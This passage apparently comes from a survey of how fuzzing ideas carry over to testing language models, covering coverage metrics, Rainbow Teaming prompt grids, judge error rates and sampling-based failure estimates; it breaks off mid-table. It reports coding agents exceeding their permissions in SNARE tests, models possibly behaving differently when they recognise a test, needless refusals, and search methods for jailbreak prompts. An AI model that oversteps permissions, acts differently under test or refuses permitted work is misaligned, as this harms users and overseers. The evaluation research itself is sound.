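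A tester can see from a fuzzer's pass rate when many inputs are malformed, but there is no equivalent measure for a language model, because it accepts any text and usually replies fluently. If a prompt makes no sense or fails to set up the intended situation, the reply is probably harmless, and the judge records a success for the target. If half of the prompts are useless for this reason, a model that fails 10% of the proper tests will appear to fail 5%.

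Perez and colleagues required only that a valid question contain a question mark, so their samples include "If you can be invisible and be invisible, would you be invincible?" In one of Slater and colleagues' audits, the auditor wrote its commands as ordinary text, so the audit never took place. The judge still gave the audit the lowest possible score, the same as for a model that had behaved perfectly. As the auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the tests of harmful compliance only when it had the software project, because its provider otherwise flagged the requests as a possible security risk and blocked them.

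A well-formed scenario can also fail to test anything. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, the opportunities to misbehave came later and among more routine material, and some target models never noticed them. The realism was needed because models may behave differently if they recognise a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) also addresses this problem.

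Testers have therefore built substitutes for the parser. In Petri 2.0, a classifier checks each of the auditor's messages before the target sees it and sends back any that seem implausible to be rewritten. Bloom's judge rates each conversation for realism and validity as well as for the behaviour being tested. In a test of whether models favour their own work, removing poorly rated conversations slightly raised the elicitation rate.

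*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) went further by checking every scenario before using it. It tests whether coding agents exceed their permissions during harmless tasks, for example by copying a password into a file. It assembles scenarios from written fragments, much as a grammar does, so no language model writes the prompts. Of 3,914 distinct candidates, only 1,000 passed all seven checks. One check requires that a careful agent can finish the task, and another requires that cautious and reckless behaviour give different results.

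SNARE also limits how far the search can narrow. Its scenarios cover 24 kinds of overreach, and each agent gets 500 runs. Each kind gets at least 15 runs, which takes up 360 of the 500. The other 140 go mostly to the scenarios that have caused the most failures so far, with a maximum of 30 runs for any one kind. These limits keep the search from spending most of its tests on one successful pattern, which is what the Gopher generator did.

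Qu and colleagues tested 20 combinations of agent software and language model over 10,000 runs. The agents exceeded their permissions in 19.51% of runs, and the rate ranged from 4.8% to 57.2% depending on the combination. These figures probably overstate how often the agents would exceed their permissions in ordinary work, because SNARE favours scenarios that have already caused failures and adds small pressures to each one.

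## What could replace code coverage when the program is a language model?

Code coverage is useful because a test cannot reveal a fault in code that it never runs. A coverage report shows which branches no test has entered, so the tester knows where to look next. Coverage can't guide the tester of a language model this way, because nearly all of the model's computation runs on every prompt.

Researchers have tried measuring which parts of a network the tests activate and counting the kinds of prompt or behaviour the tests include. Measuring activation can distinguish a varied set of tests from a repetitive one, but it is a poor way to locate failures. Using a grid of topics and styles to guide the search spreads it across many kinds of failure, but only the kinds that somebody thought to list.

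### Running all the code with ten inputs

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. The code for this arithmetic is short and has few branches. The weights hold what the network has learned, so the program may run exactly the same instructions for two prompts that get opposite answers.

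*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compared code coverage with neuron activation in 15 networks built for tasks such as recognising images, steering a car and detecting malware. Ten randomly chosen inputs executed every line of each network's code, but strongly activated at most a third of any network's neurons, and less than 2% in the three largest.

### Counting active neurons

Pei and colleagues therefore proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold t on at least one test input:

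neuron coverage = (number of neurons with activation above t on at least one input) ÷ (number of neurons in the network)

Suppose a network has four neurons and the tester has two inputs.

| Neuron | Activation on input A | Activation on input B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, input A covers neurons 1 and 4, and input B adds neuron 2, so coverage rises from 50% to 75%. With a threshold of 0.75, both inputs cover only neuron 1, so B appears to add nothing.

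Pei and colleagues assumed that each neuron tends to detect its own feature of the input. They imagined an image classifier with one neuron for noses and another for the colour red, which mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. Ordinary test photos would rarely include such a face, so the mistake would go unnoticed. Neuron coverage could miss it too, because a photo of a pale face and a photo of a red car together cover both neurons without testing the combination that fails.

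Activations reflect what kind of input a network receives. In a digit recogniser with 268 neurons, an image activated about 84 of them. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, while images of different digits shared 46.

The evidence that neuron coverage helps find failures was weaker from the start. Pei and colleagues altered images until similar networks disagreed about them, with and without the extra goal of activating unused neurons. In three runs on handwritten digits, the extra goal reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. The altered images ended up further from the originals, which Pei and colleagues count as greater diversity, but this distance does not measure how much the failures differ from one another.

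In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) object to treating neurons like lines of code. A neuron whose activation is below the coverage threshold can still affect the network's answer, whereas a line that never runs has no effect on the result. Activations in a layer also tend to rise and fall together, which a count of single neurons doesn't capture.

### Measuring how activations vary together

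Yuan and colleagues proposed a different criterion, Neural Coverage or NLC, which is based on covariance. The covariance of two neurons is positive if their activations tend to be high on the same inputs, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which measures how widely its activation spreads around the average. For a layer with m neurons, the score is

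layer score = (1/m²) × (sum of |cov(i, j)| over all pairs of neurons i and j)

where each neuron also pairs with itself. NLC is the sum of the layer scores.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and both have an activation of 1 on the first input and −1 on the second. Both variances are 1, and the covariance, counted once in each order, is also 1, so the score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1. If we add two inputs on which the neurons take opposite values, 1 and −1, then −1 and 1, the tests include all four combinations, but the covariance drops to zero and the score falls to 0.5.

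Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that a measure that can fall when tests are added should not count as coverage. Yuan and colleagues' measure, NLC, avoids such falls by ignoring any input that lowers the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' example, a neuron has activations of +10 and −10 on two inputs and +5 and −5 on two others. If the larger pair comes first, the variance is 100 and the smaller pair is ignored, whereas the reverse order gives a variance that starts at 25 and ends at 62.5. In their experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to tell what share of the network's behaviour is still untested.

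### "Antidote or Placebo?"

Most of this research used image classifiers. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage criteria on transformers, the type of network used in today's language models.

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | A neuron exceeds a fixed threshold |
| K-multisection coverage | A neuron's activation falls in a new section of its normal range |
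| Boundary coverage | A neuron goes above or below the range seen in training |
| Strong activation coverage | A neuron goes above that range |
| NLC | Activations in a layer vary more, separately or together |
| NLC+ | The same, but ignoring inputs that lower the score |
| Causality-aware coverage | The tests reveal more of the causal links between neurons |

The paper's description of the set-up lists six models and six tasks, although its introduction gives the totals as five and four. The models were BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, GPT-2, LLaMA and T5, the largest of which had 7 billion parameters. Four of the tasks were classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review was positive, and the other two were translation and summarisation. Some criteria were run at several thresholds, which made 11 settings. The main results cover 33 configurations, which combine these settings with three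 models or model types.

Ren and colleagues tested whether coverage responds specifically to inputs that cause errors or to any new input. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered sets. In one, small changes such as typos left the model's answer the same. In the other, similar changes made the answer wrong. For example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" in a question did not affect the model's answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" did.

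On average, the texts that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than the harmless changes did (the results section also gives this figure as 0.28%). The difference was statistically significant for several criteria, but usually tiny. In GPT-type models, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with the harmless changes and by 22.1 with the harmful ones, so a fuzzer that followed it would mostly collect unusual spellings. Plain neuron coverage at its highest threshold separated the two better, with rises of 1.9 and 4.1 points.

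Ren and colleagues may have missed some of the difference because they averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text. A strong reaction to one misspelt word could largely disappear in the average for a long passage.

Coverage was a much better indicator of how varied the tests were. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with a set of equal size made by slightly altering a small sample of them, and with a larger set made in the same way. They expected coverage to be highest for the original texts and lowest for the smaller altered set. Coverage followed this order in 26 of 33 configurations on classification tasks and 18 of 22 on translation and summarisation. A random order would match about one time in six.

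They also tested whether coverage rises when a set includes more categories, comparing 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split between two categories. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. Adding texts can never lower a threshold-based score, so the comparison between the two sets of 5,000 is more informative.

Ren and colleagues took the expected order in their first diversity test from Yuan and colleagues. Kim and colleagues dispute using such orders as a standard, because a criterion can measure coverage properly without ranking tests by diversity. The results therefore show that these criteria can partly measure variety, which is useful when choosing texts to label or train on, but not that the more varied set would find more failures.

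Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide a fuzzer. It altered 1,000 starting texts by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. If an altered text raised coverage, the fuzzer kept it for further changes. Out of 10,000 new texts on the classification tasks, random changes produced 1,589 that made the model answer wrongly. Guidance by neuron coverage produced 1,604, strong activation coverage 1,801, boundary coverage 1,815, and all three together 2,045.

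The abstract's figure of 4.56% is the difference between 1,589 and 2,045 as a share of the 10,000 texts. The combined guidance found 29% more errors. The introduction's figure for the increase, 3.35%, matches none of the reported results.

Some of the gain may come from repeated changes to the same text rather than from coverage. The random baseline seems to have altered only the original texts, while the guided fuzzer also altered texts it had already changed. Several changes to a text are more likely to alter a model's answer than one change, and they sometimes alter the text's meaning too. A fairer baseline would have kept altered texts at random and changed them again. The experiment also gave each method the same number of texts rather than the same amount of time. Combined guidance took about 265 seconds on the classification tasks and more than two hours on the others, but Ren and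 colleagues give no time for random changes.

### Why attack prompts raised coverage in another study

In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) report a result that seems to conflict with this one. They tested four language models with between 125 million and 27 billion parameters, measuring how much neuron coverage rose when they added 500 queries of different kinds to 1,500 ordinary questions. The added queries were paraphrases of the ordinary questions, plainly worded harmful requests, or harmful requests rewritten as attacks with templates meant to get past a model's safeguards. The table gives the average relative increase for each model's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward layers, which then process each token separately.

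| Queries added | Attention layers | Feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of ordinary questions | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| Harmful requests, plainly worded | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Harmful requests, rewritten as attacks | 15.2% | 3.0% |

Both findings can be true because the studies compared different things. Ren and colleagues' harmless and harmful changes differed by a few characters or words. Zhou and colleagues' attacks differed from the ordinary questions in subject, length and form as well as in their effect on the model. They did not put harmless requests into the same templates, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the unusual wording from that of the harmful behaviour.

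The wording of the attacks probably affects coverage a great deal. The attacks raised coverage more than twice as much as plainly worded harmful requests did. The largest rise, 24%, was in Pythia-12B, which has no safety training, so the attacks cannot have raised its coverage by getting past learned safeguards. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unusual templates may explain part of the effect in such models.

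Zhou and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise attacks from the number of active neurons in each part of a model, and it was right 93.61% of the time on average. Attacks therefore leave a regular trace in these models, but a tester could use it only to notice that a whole type of prompt was missing from the tests. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that the trace would be little help in choosing between two similar prompts when only one causes a failure.

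The measure also has to divide the model's behaviour finely enough, but not too finely. In Ren and colleagues' study, neuron coverage of BERT at the lowest threshold was already 100% before they added any altered texts. One of Zhou and colleagues' other criteria divided behaviour too finely. It recorded which neuron was most active in each layer and counted the distinct patterns. In the attention layers of a Llama 2 model, 1,500 questions produced 1,500 patterns. Adding 500 paraphrases raised the count by 33.0%, and adding 500 attacks instead raised it by 33.3%. Almost every prompt counted as new, so the criterion measured little more than the number of prompts.

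### Features instead of neurons

Some newer work measures coverage using features instead of neurons. The features come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a feature, and researchers can often match it to a recognisable concept. A tester could count how many features a set of prompts activates and look at the inactive ones to see which subjects are missing.

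*Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) measured the share of features that prompts activated in five dictionaries from two models. With enough prompts, several dictionaries for a model's first layer reached more than 99%. Coverage was lower in deeper layers, where some features are very rare and others may never activate at all. An inactive feature may therefore represent a subject that the tests missed, or it may be one that no realistic prompt would activate. Unreachable code causes a similar problem in ordinary software.

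*Less is Enough* (2026) uses features to build varied training data. It lists the features relevant to a task, finds the ones that existing examples don't activate, and generates new examples to activate them. The paper describes its coverage measure as exact, but this is true by definition because the measure counts the same features that define coverage. It cannot reveal a concept that is missing from the feature dictionary.

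Feature coverage has a serious limit for anyone looking for rare failures. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that an autoencoder cannot reliably recover a concept that is absent or extremely rare in the activations it learns from. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text may have no feature for an unusual situation, so a tester could reach full coverage without ever testing that situation. None of these three papers tests whether higher feature coverage leads to finding more failures.

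### Grids of topics and styles

A tester can also ignore the model's internals and cover different kinds of prompt. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, did this with *quality-diversity search*, which looks for many different solutions that each work well, rather than for one best solution. They made a grid with ten risk categories, such as fraud, along one side and ten attack styles, such as role play, along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The search repeats these steps:

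1. Choose a prompt from the grid at random, and a different cell to improve. The search favours cells whose current prompts work badly.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to suit the new cell's category and style.
3. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to the old one.
4. Send the new prompt to the target model, and have a judge compare the reply with the reply to the cell's current prompt.
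5. Keep whichever prompt drew the less safe reply.

This resembles coverage-guided fuzzing, with cells in place of branches. A second success in the same cell counts only if it replaces the first, so the search is rewarded less for repetition than Perez and colleagues' generator was. After 2,000 rounds against Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models, about 92% of the prompts in the grid led to an unsafe reply.

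Samvelyan and colleagues searched for trivia questions that a model answers wrongly. Rewriting earlier questions filled 97% of the grid's cells, compared with 90% when they wrote every question from scratch, and produced more varied questions.

The grid alone does not guarantee variety. Without the check on wording in step 3, 99% of the prompts succeeded, but Self-BLEU, the measure of similar wording, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had reused nearly the same prompt in many cells, which can make one weakness look like dozens, much as one bug can produce thousands of "unique" crashes.

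### Who writes the list

A grid can contain only the categories its designers chose. Samvelyan and colleagues based their risk categories on those of Llama Guard, a classifier that detects unsafe text. Two later methods, *RainbowPlus* (2025) and *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025), also use categories from versions of Llama Guard. Methods that start from the same list are all likely to miss a harm that is not on it, and agreement between their results provides no evidence about that harm.

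Lists of behaviours or scenarios have the same limit, but they can cover failures unrelated to attack styles, such as SNARE's 24 kinds of overreach by coding agents. Adding dimensions to a grid quickly increases the number of cells to test. Ten categories, ten styles and ten languages make 1,000 cells, and testing each cell 20 times takes 20,000 conversations.

When a system has written instructions, the tester can take the list from those. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) proposes a way to check whether a set of tests covers each requirement in a prompt. The method measures how unpredictable the text of a test is to a language model given the prompt, then emphasises one requirement and measures again. If the test becomes more predictable by at least a set amount, it counts as covering that requirement. In the earlier example of a function that must sort a list without changing the original,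 emphasising the second part should make a test that checks the original list more predictable. This shows that a test is related to a requirement, but the test may still check it badly. The method also cannot find requirements that nobody wrote down.

### What a filled cell shows

If a cell holds a prompt that made the target model fail, the tester knows that at least one such prompt exists, but not how often it works or how many other prompts of the same kind would work. Some filled cells contain no failure, because the search keeps its best attempt even if the target answered safely.

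A prompt can also fail to match its cell's label. Samvelyan and colleagues choose the cell first and then ask a language model to write a prompt for it, so they don't have to classify the prompt afterwards. One of their two success measures checks that the reply fits the risk category, but neither checks the attack style. In code coverage, by contrast, running the program determines which branch a test has reached.

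A cell without a failure is even weaker evidence, as Samvelyan and colleagues found when they tried to repair a model. They ran their search 15 times against a Llama 2 chat model and trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the runs. On the 300 prompts from the other three runs, the share of unsafe replies fell from 92% to 0.3%, so almost every cell appeared safe. A new search against the retrained model still found prompts that drew unsafe replies in 39% of cells. The model had learned to refuse prompts like those from the earlier runs, but not every prompt that fitted the same categories and styles.

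Whether a cell is marked as a model failure also depends on the judge. In a separate grid of cyberattack prompts, an automatic judge marked every cell as a successful attack against each of four models. Human experts agreed on only 80% to 94% of the prompts, depending on the model.

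## How is a failure recognised when nothing crashes?

In a large test of a language model, a judge usually decides which answers are failures, and judges sometimes miss real failures or flag harmless answers. If failures are rare, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 can produce about 100 false flags for every real failure. In recent tests on difficult answers, judges were wrong far more often than that.

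### The oracles a fuzzer uses

A crash is easy to confirm, because the tester can run the same file again and see the program fail. Sanitizers turn other faults into crashes. Besides AddressSanitizer, *Mutation Analysis* (2022) lists tools that detect uses of uninitialised memory, operations the programming language leaves undefined, and data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at once without coordinating. *Pipe-Cleaner* (2024) points out that fuzzers that rely on crashes still mostly find flaws such as memory corruption and miss other security flaws.

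*Differential testing*, which compares two implementations of one standard, such as two JavaScript engines, can find some failures that don't cause a crash. If the results differ, at least one program is wrong, and nobody has to work out the right answer beforehand. But the difference doesn't show which program is at fault, and the method misses mistakes that both programs share. Many differences are harmless. *SmartOracle* (2026) reports that most set-ups flag any difference in output or error codes. Analysts then have many reports to sort by hand, even after writing rules to filter out the known harmless ones.

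When nothing crashes, a judge can detect a failure by comparing the answer with a written description of the failure, such as "gives practical help with a crime". But the description leaves room for interpretation, and running the judge again may only repeat any mistake it made.

### When false flags outnumber real failures

Suppose a behaviour occurs in one answer in 100,000. The judge flags 90% of the answers that show it, and wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. An evaluator who collects a million answers can expect these results:

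| | Answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Show the behaviour | 10 | 9 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | 1,000 |

The judge flags about 0.1% of answers, which is 100 times the true rate of harmful answers, and fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. A judge that missed no harmful answers would add only one more correct flag. For half the flags to be correct, the judge could wrongly flag only about one in 110,000 harmless answers.

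*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels posts that may break the site's rules. If 0.1% of views go to posts that do break them and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false. The team therefore writes its prompts mainly to reduce false flags, while keeping the share of violations caught above a minimum.

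Developers do try to measure rates this low. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 Thinking to grade replies that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave in ordinary use. It flagged 3.7 replies per 100,000 for unsafe help with self-harm and 4.6 for extremism. Even if every self-harm flag was wrong, the grader made only 3.7 false flags per 100,000 replies, far fewer than the judge in the example. But the total doesn't show how many flags were correct, and Williams and colleagues caution that their graders, though validated, may be imperfect.

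### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges. Let p be the true rate of the behaviour, r the judge's *sensitivity* (the share of real failures it flags) and f its *false positive rate* (the share of harmless answers it flags). Then

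measured rate = r × p + f × (1 − p)

p = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

In the example, the measured rate is 0.001009. Subtracting 0.001 leaves 0.000009, and dividing by 0.899 gives 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

The correction depends on having the right value of f. The table shows what happens if the judge wrongly flags 100 harmless answers per 100,000 but the evaluator believes the number is 90 or 110. All figures are per 100,000 answers.

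| True rate | Measured rate | Estimate with f = 90 | Estimate with f = 100 | Estimate with f = 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,595 | 5,011 | 5,000 | 4,989 |
| 100 | 190 | 111 | 100 | 89 |
| 1 | 101 | 12 | 1 | −10 |

A 10% error in f hardly matters for a common failure, but for the rare one it makes the estimate either 12 times too high or negative.

People would have to check more than ten million harmless answers before the typical random error in the estimate of f fell to the size of the true rate. Even an exact value of f would not be enough with only a million answers, because the number of false flags typically varies by about 32 by chance from one million answers to the next, and there are only nine true flags to detect. The correction becomes more necessary but less reliable as f makes up more of the measured rate. Dobi and colleagues apply it when f exceeds about a tenth of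 the measured rate, and in the example f is 99% of it.

The method also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same from one set of answers to another. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a human annotator checked one judge's verdicts on 855 pairs of answers from AI agents, one given with a memory of earlier tasks and one without. The judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe answers given without memory and 16.5% of those given with it. Correcting the second set using error rates from the first would give an estimate of 32% unsafe answers, but the annotator found 21%.

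Since the correction needs human labels anyway, Lee and colleagues worked out when it is better to ignore the judge and have people label a random sample of answers. Suppose the judge can label an unlimited number of answers and is right 99% of the time on both failures and harmless answers. By their formula, the corrected estimate is more precise than the human labels alone only if the true failure rate is between about 1% and 99%. If the judge is instead right less than 85% of the time, the corrected estimate is never more precise than the human labels alone.

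An evaluator can estimate rare failures more accurately by having people read every flagged answer. In the example, people would read about 1,009 answers instead of a million and find nine real failures. Dividing nine by the sensitivity, 0.9, gives an estimate of ten. False flags no longer affect the result, although a count of nine is still uncertain by about a third. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for documented pregnancies and fetal harm, takes a similar approach. It applies the correction only to reports selected by a first screening, and 78% of those reports were true cases.

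Reading a judge's flags can't show which defects it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that recognised only about a fifth of the known types of defect in AI agents that handle transactions. In one case it flagged nothing, and no correction can recover the true defect rate from zero flags.

### How reliable are safety judges?

Several recent studies had people check a safety judge's verdicts. *SARSteer* (2025) did this for models that take spoken input, using annotators who did not know the judge's verdicts. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) used two safety experts. It reports false positive and false negative rates of 3.7% and 9.6% as shares of all 270 answers. The table instead gives errors as shares of the harmful or harmless answers, and the totals for that study are estimates based on its other figures.

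| Study | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 3 of 186 (2%) | 43 of 314 (14%) |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, without memory | 4 of 83 (5%) | 35 of 772 (5%) |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 2 of 177 (1%) | 112 of 678 (17%) |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 26 of about 195 (13%) | 10 of about 75 (13%) |

These false positive rates are 45 to 165 times the one in the worked example. They come from tests designed to provoke unsafe answers, where harmless answers often discuss dangerous subjects, so the rates would probably be much lower in ordinary use.

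Which error is more common also depends on the judge. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, a judge called Fanar missed 5 to 20 violations, depending on the prompt, for each compliant answer it wrongly flagged. Another judge made more false flags than misses. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges recognised explicit harm, such as violence, better than unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance.

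*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic result. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, either directly or using one of four methods for getting past a model's safeguards. People rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four established judges were right only slightly more than half the time on average.

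The judges may do better on answers in general, because people labelled only those that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. That left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The result still suggests that a second judge is a poor check on the first. (The paper's figures conflict on how many of StrongREJECT's flags were correct. It counts 1,437 harmful answers, which is 22% of the total, but prints 78%.) Voting may not help much either, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17% on answers that the other three all got wrong.

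False flags become a bigger problem when a search continues until the judge flags something. If a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers, it has a 63% chance of wrongly flagging at least one in a set of 1,000. One attack method in *A Coin Flip for Safety* makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its flags that were correct.

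*Chain of Risk* (2026) reports a better result. Two judges and three people scored 80 samples, and the judges agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with one another. For the models' written reasoning, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.74. This supports using those judges to compare how severe failures are, but a balanced sample of 80 is too small to measure a false positive rate near one in 1,000.

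### Choosing a threshold

A judge that gives a score needs a threshold for what counts as a failure. Angell and colleagues used StrongREJECT, which scores answers 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counted 0.75 or more as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted anything above 0.5, which is the same rule on that scale. When Angell and colleagues measured flattery and invented facts, they required at least 50 out of 100 for both the behaviour and coherence, so that gibberish would not count.

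Raising the threshold reduces false flags but causes more misses. It can't help if the judge gives harmful and harmless answers similar scores. One judge in *A Coin Flip for Safety* scored a random harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B higher than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

Answers that partly comply with a harmful request are especially hard to classify, so a study's failure rate can depend heavily on how it treats them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts them as harmful. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 answers, including extra cases where automatic judges had disagreed, and classed 108 as ambiguous or partial. On the other 132, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times and Llama Guard 102 times.

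### Looking for disagreement between models

Differential testing of language models lets an evaluator search for problems without describing each failure in advance. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used it to look for faults in model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer's models should behave. Their method has four steps:

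1. Draw 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, and have language models write requests in which the two values conflict. Add versions that lean towards one value or the other.
2. Send the requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.
3. Have Claude 4 Opus write a scale for each value, from 0 for answers that strongly oppose it to 6 for answers that strongly favour it, and score every answer on that scale.
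4. Calculate the standard deviation of the models' scores for each value, and take the larger of the two as the measure of disagreement.

The team counted disagreement of 1.5 or more as high. Six models scoring 5 and six scoring 2 would just reach that threshold. More than 70,000 of about 300,000 varied requests reached it.

They then checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. An answer failed if at least two of the three judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

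| Sample of 1,000 requests | At least one model fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Disagreement is therefore a useful filter, because it raises the share of real problems among the requests and so makes each flag more likely to be correct. Zhang and colleagues focused mostly on requests that all five models failed, because these often exposed contradictions in the specification. For example, one rule required models to assume good intentions, while others required them to withhold risky information. Disagreement between two Claude models also exposed needless refusals, including a refusal to provide a study plan in synthetic biology.

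The results still depend on the judges. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. Of the requests with the most disagreement, all five models failed on 9.7% by majority vote, but on 49.4% if a single judge's objection was enough.

Models can also agree and still fail. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which Zhang and colleagues consider a breach of the specification's rule on presenting any point of view. Nor does disagreement always indicate a failure, since all five models gave passing answers to 17.9% of the requests that divided them. Models from different companies don't share a specification, so they can differ without either being wrong, whereas two JavaScript engines follow the same specification and a difference between them means at least one is wrong. A language model may even give different answers to the same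 request.

### Counting failures instead of flags

*Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) notes that "a bug is not a failing input" and counts each combination of sanitizer error and stack trace only once per run. Such grouping is approximate. Klees and colleagues traced crashes with 595 different stack hashes, which are short codes calculated from part of the stack trace, to nine bugs. Stack hashes can also merge separate bugs that crash in the same shared function. Manès and colleagues knew of no direct test of the method's assumption that similar crashes come from similar bugs.

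A language model's answer has no stack trace, so evaluators usually group failures by wording or topic. The Gopher generator's many questions about being invisible may have exposed only one weakness. Zhang and colleagues converted each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and chose requests whose embeddings were far apart, favouring those with more disagreement. This reduced about 70,000 high-disagreement requests to 43,960. But the similarity of two requests may not show whether they fail for the same reason. Klees and colleagues could check their groups by seeing which crashes stopped after each bug fix. Retraining a language model is a much less precise test, because it can change the answers to many unrelated prompts.

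False flags can also share a cause. All 43 in *SARSteer* were answers that refused the request and then added harmless related material, such as advice on prevention, so correcting how the judge treats such answers would remove them all.

Whether to count duplicates depends on the purpose of the test. A developer deciding what to repair can treat 1,000 flagged answers with the same cause as one failure, but estimating how often users will encounter that failure requires counting every correctly flagged answer.

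## How often does a model fail on one fixed prompt?

One safe answer to a prompt is weak evidence that the next answer will be safe. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, the model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

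A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. A single answer reveals little about it. Two prompts that each drew one safe answer look the same, even if the model fails on one of them once in 20 attempts and on the other once in a million. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts have an elicitation probability above zero but below 1%, including prompts that the model usually refuses.

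### One greedy answer and 10,000 sampled ones

Greedy decoding is a poor way to estimate the elicitation probability because it does not sample. Suppose a model's first token decides whether it refuses, and the only refusing token has a probability of 0.6. Greedy decoding always refuses, although 40% of sampled answers would comply. If there is instead one complying token with a probability of 0.3 and seven refusing tokens with 0.1 each, greedy decoding always complies, although 70% of sampled answers would refuse.

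Angell and colleagues compared the two approaches on five models trained to refuse harmful requests. They used plainly worded requests, with no attempt to get past the models' safeguards, and sampled answers at temperature 1. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
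| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the count rises from one request to 56. The right-hand column counts each request once, whether it drew one harmful answer or 9,000, so it does not give failure rates. The count also depends on the judge, since one false flag in 10,000 answers is enough to include a request. But false flags probably don't explain most of the increase, because for 82% of the requests the same judge flagged none of Olmo-3-7B's 10,000 answers.

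The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. When Angell and colleagues took few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request, it failed on more. This can happen when one model fails often on a few requests and another fails rarely on many.

### The decoding rule changes the answer

An elicitation probability belongs to a prompt, a model and a decoding rule together. Suppose again that the first token decides the matter, and that the model gives refusal a probability of 0.98 and compliance 0.02. The same network then has these elicitation probabilities:

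| Decoding rule | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.04% |
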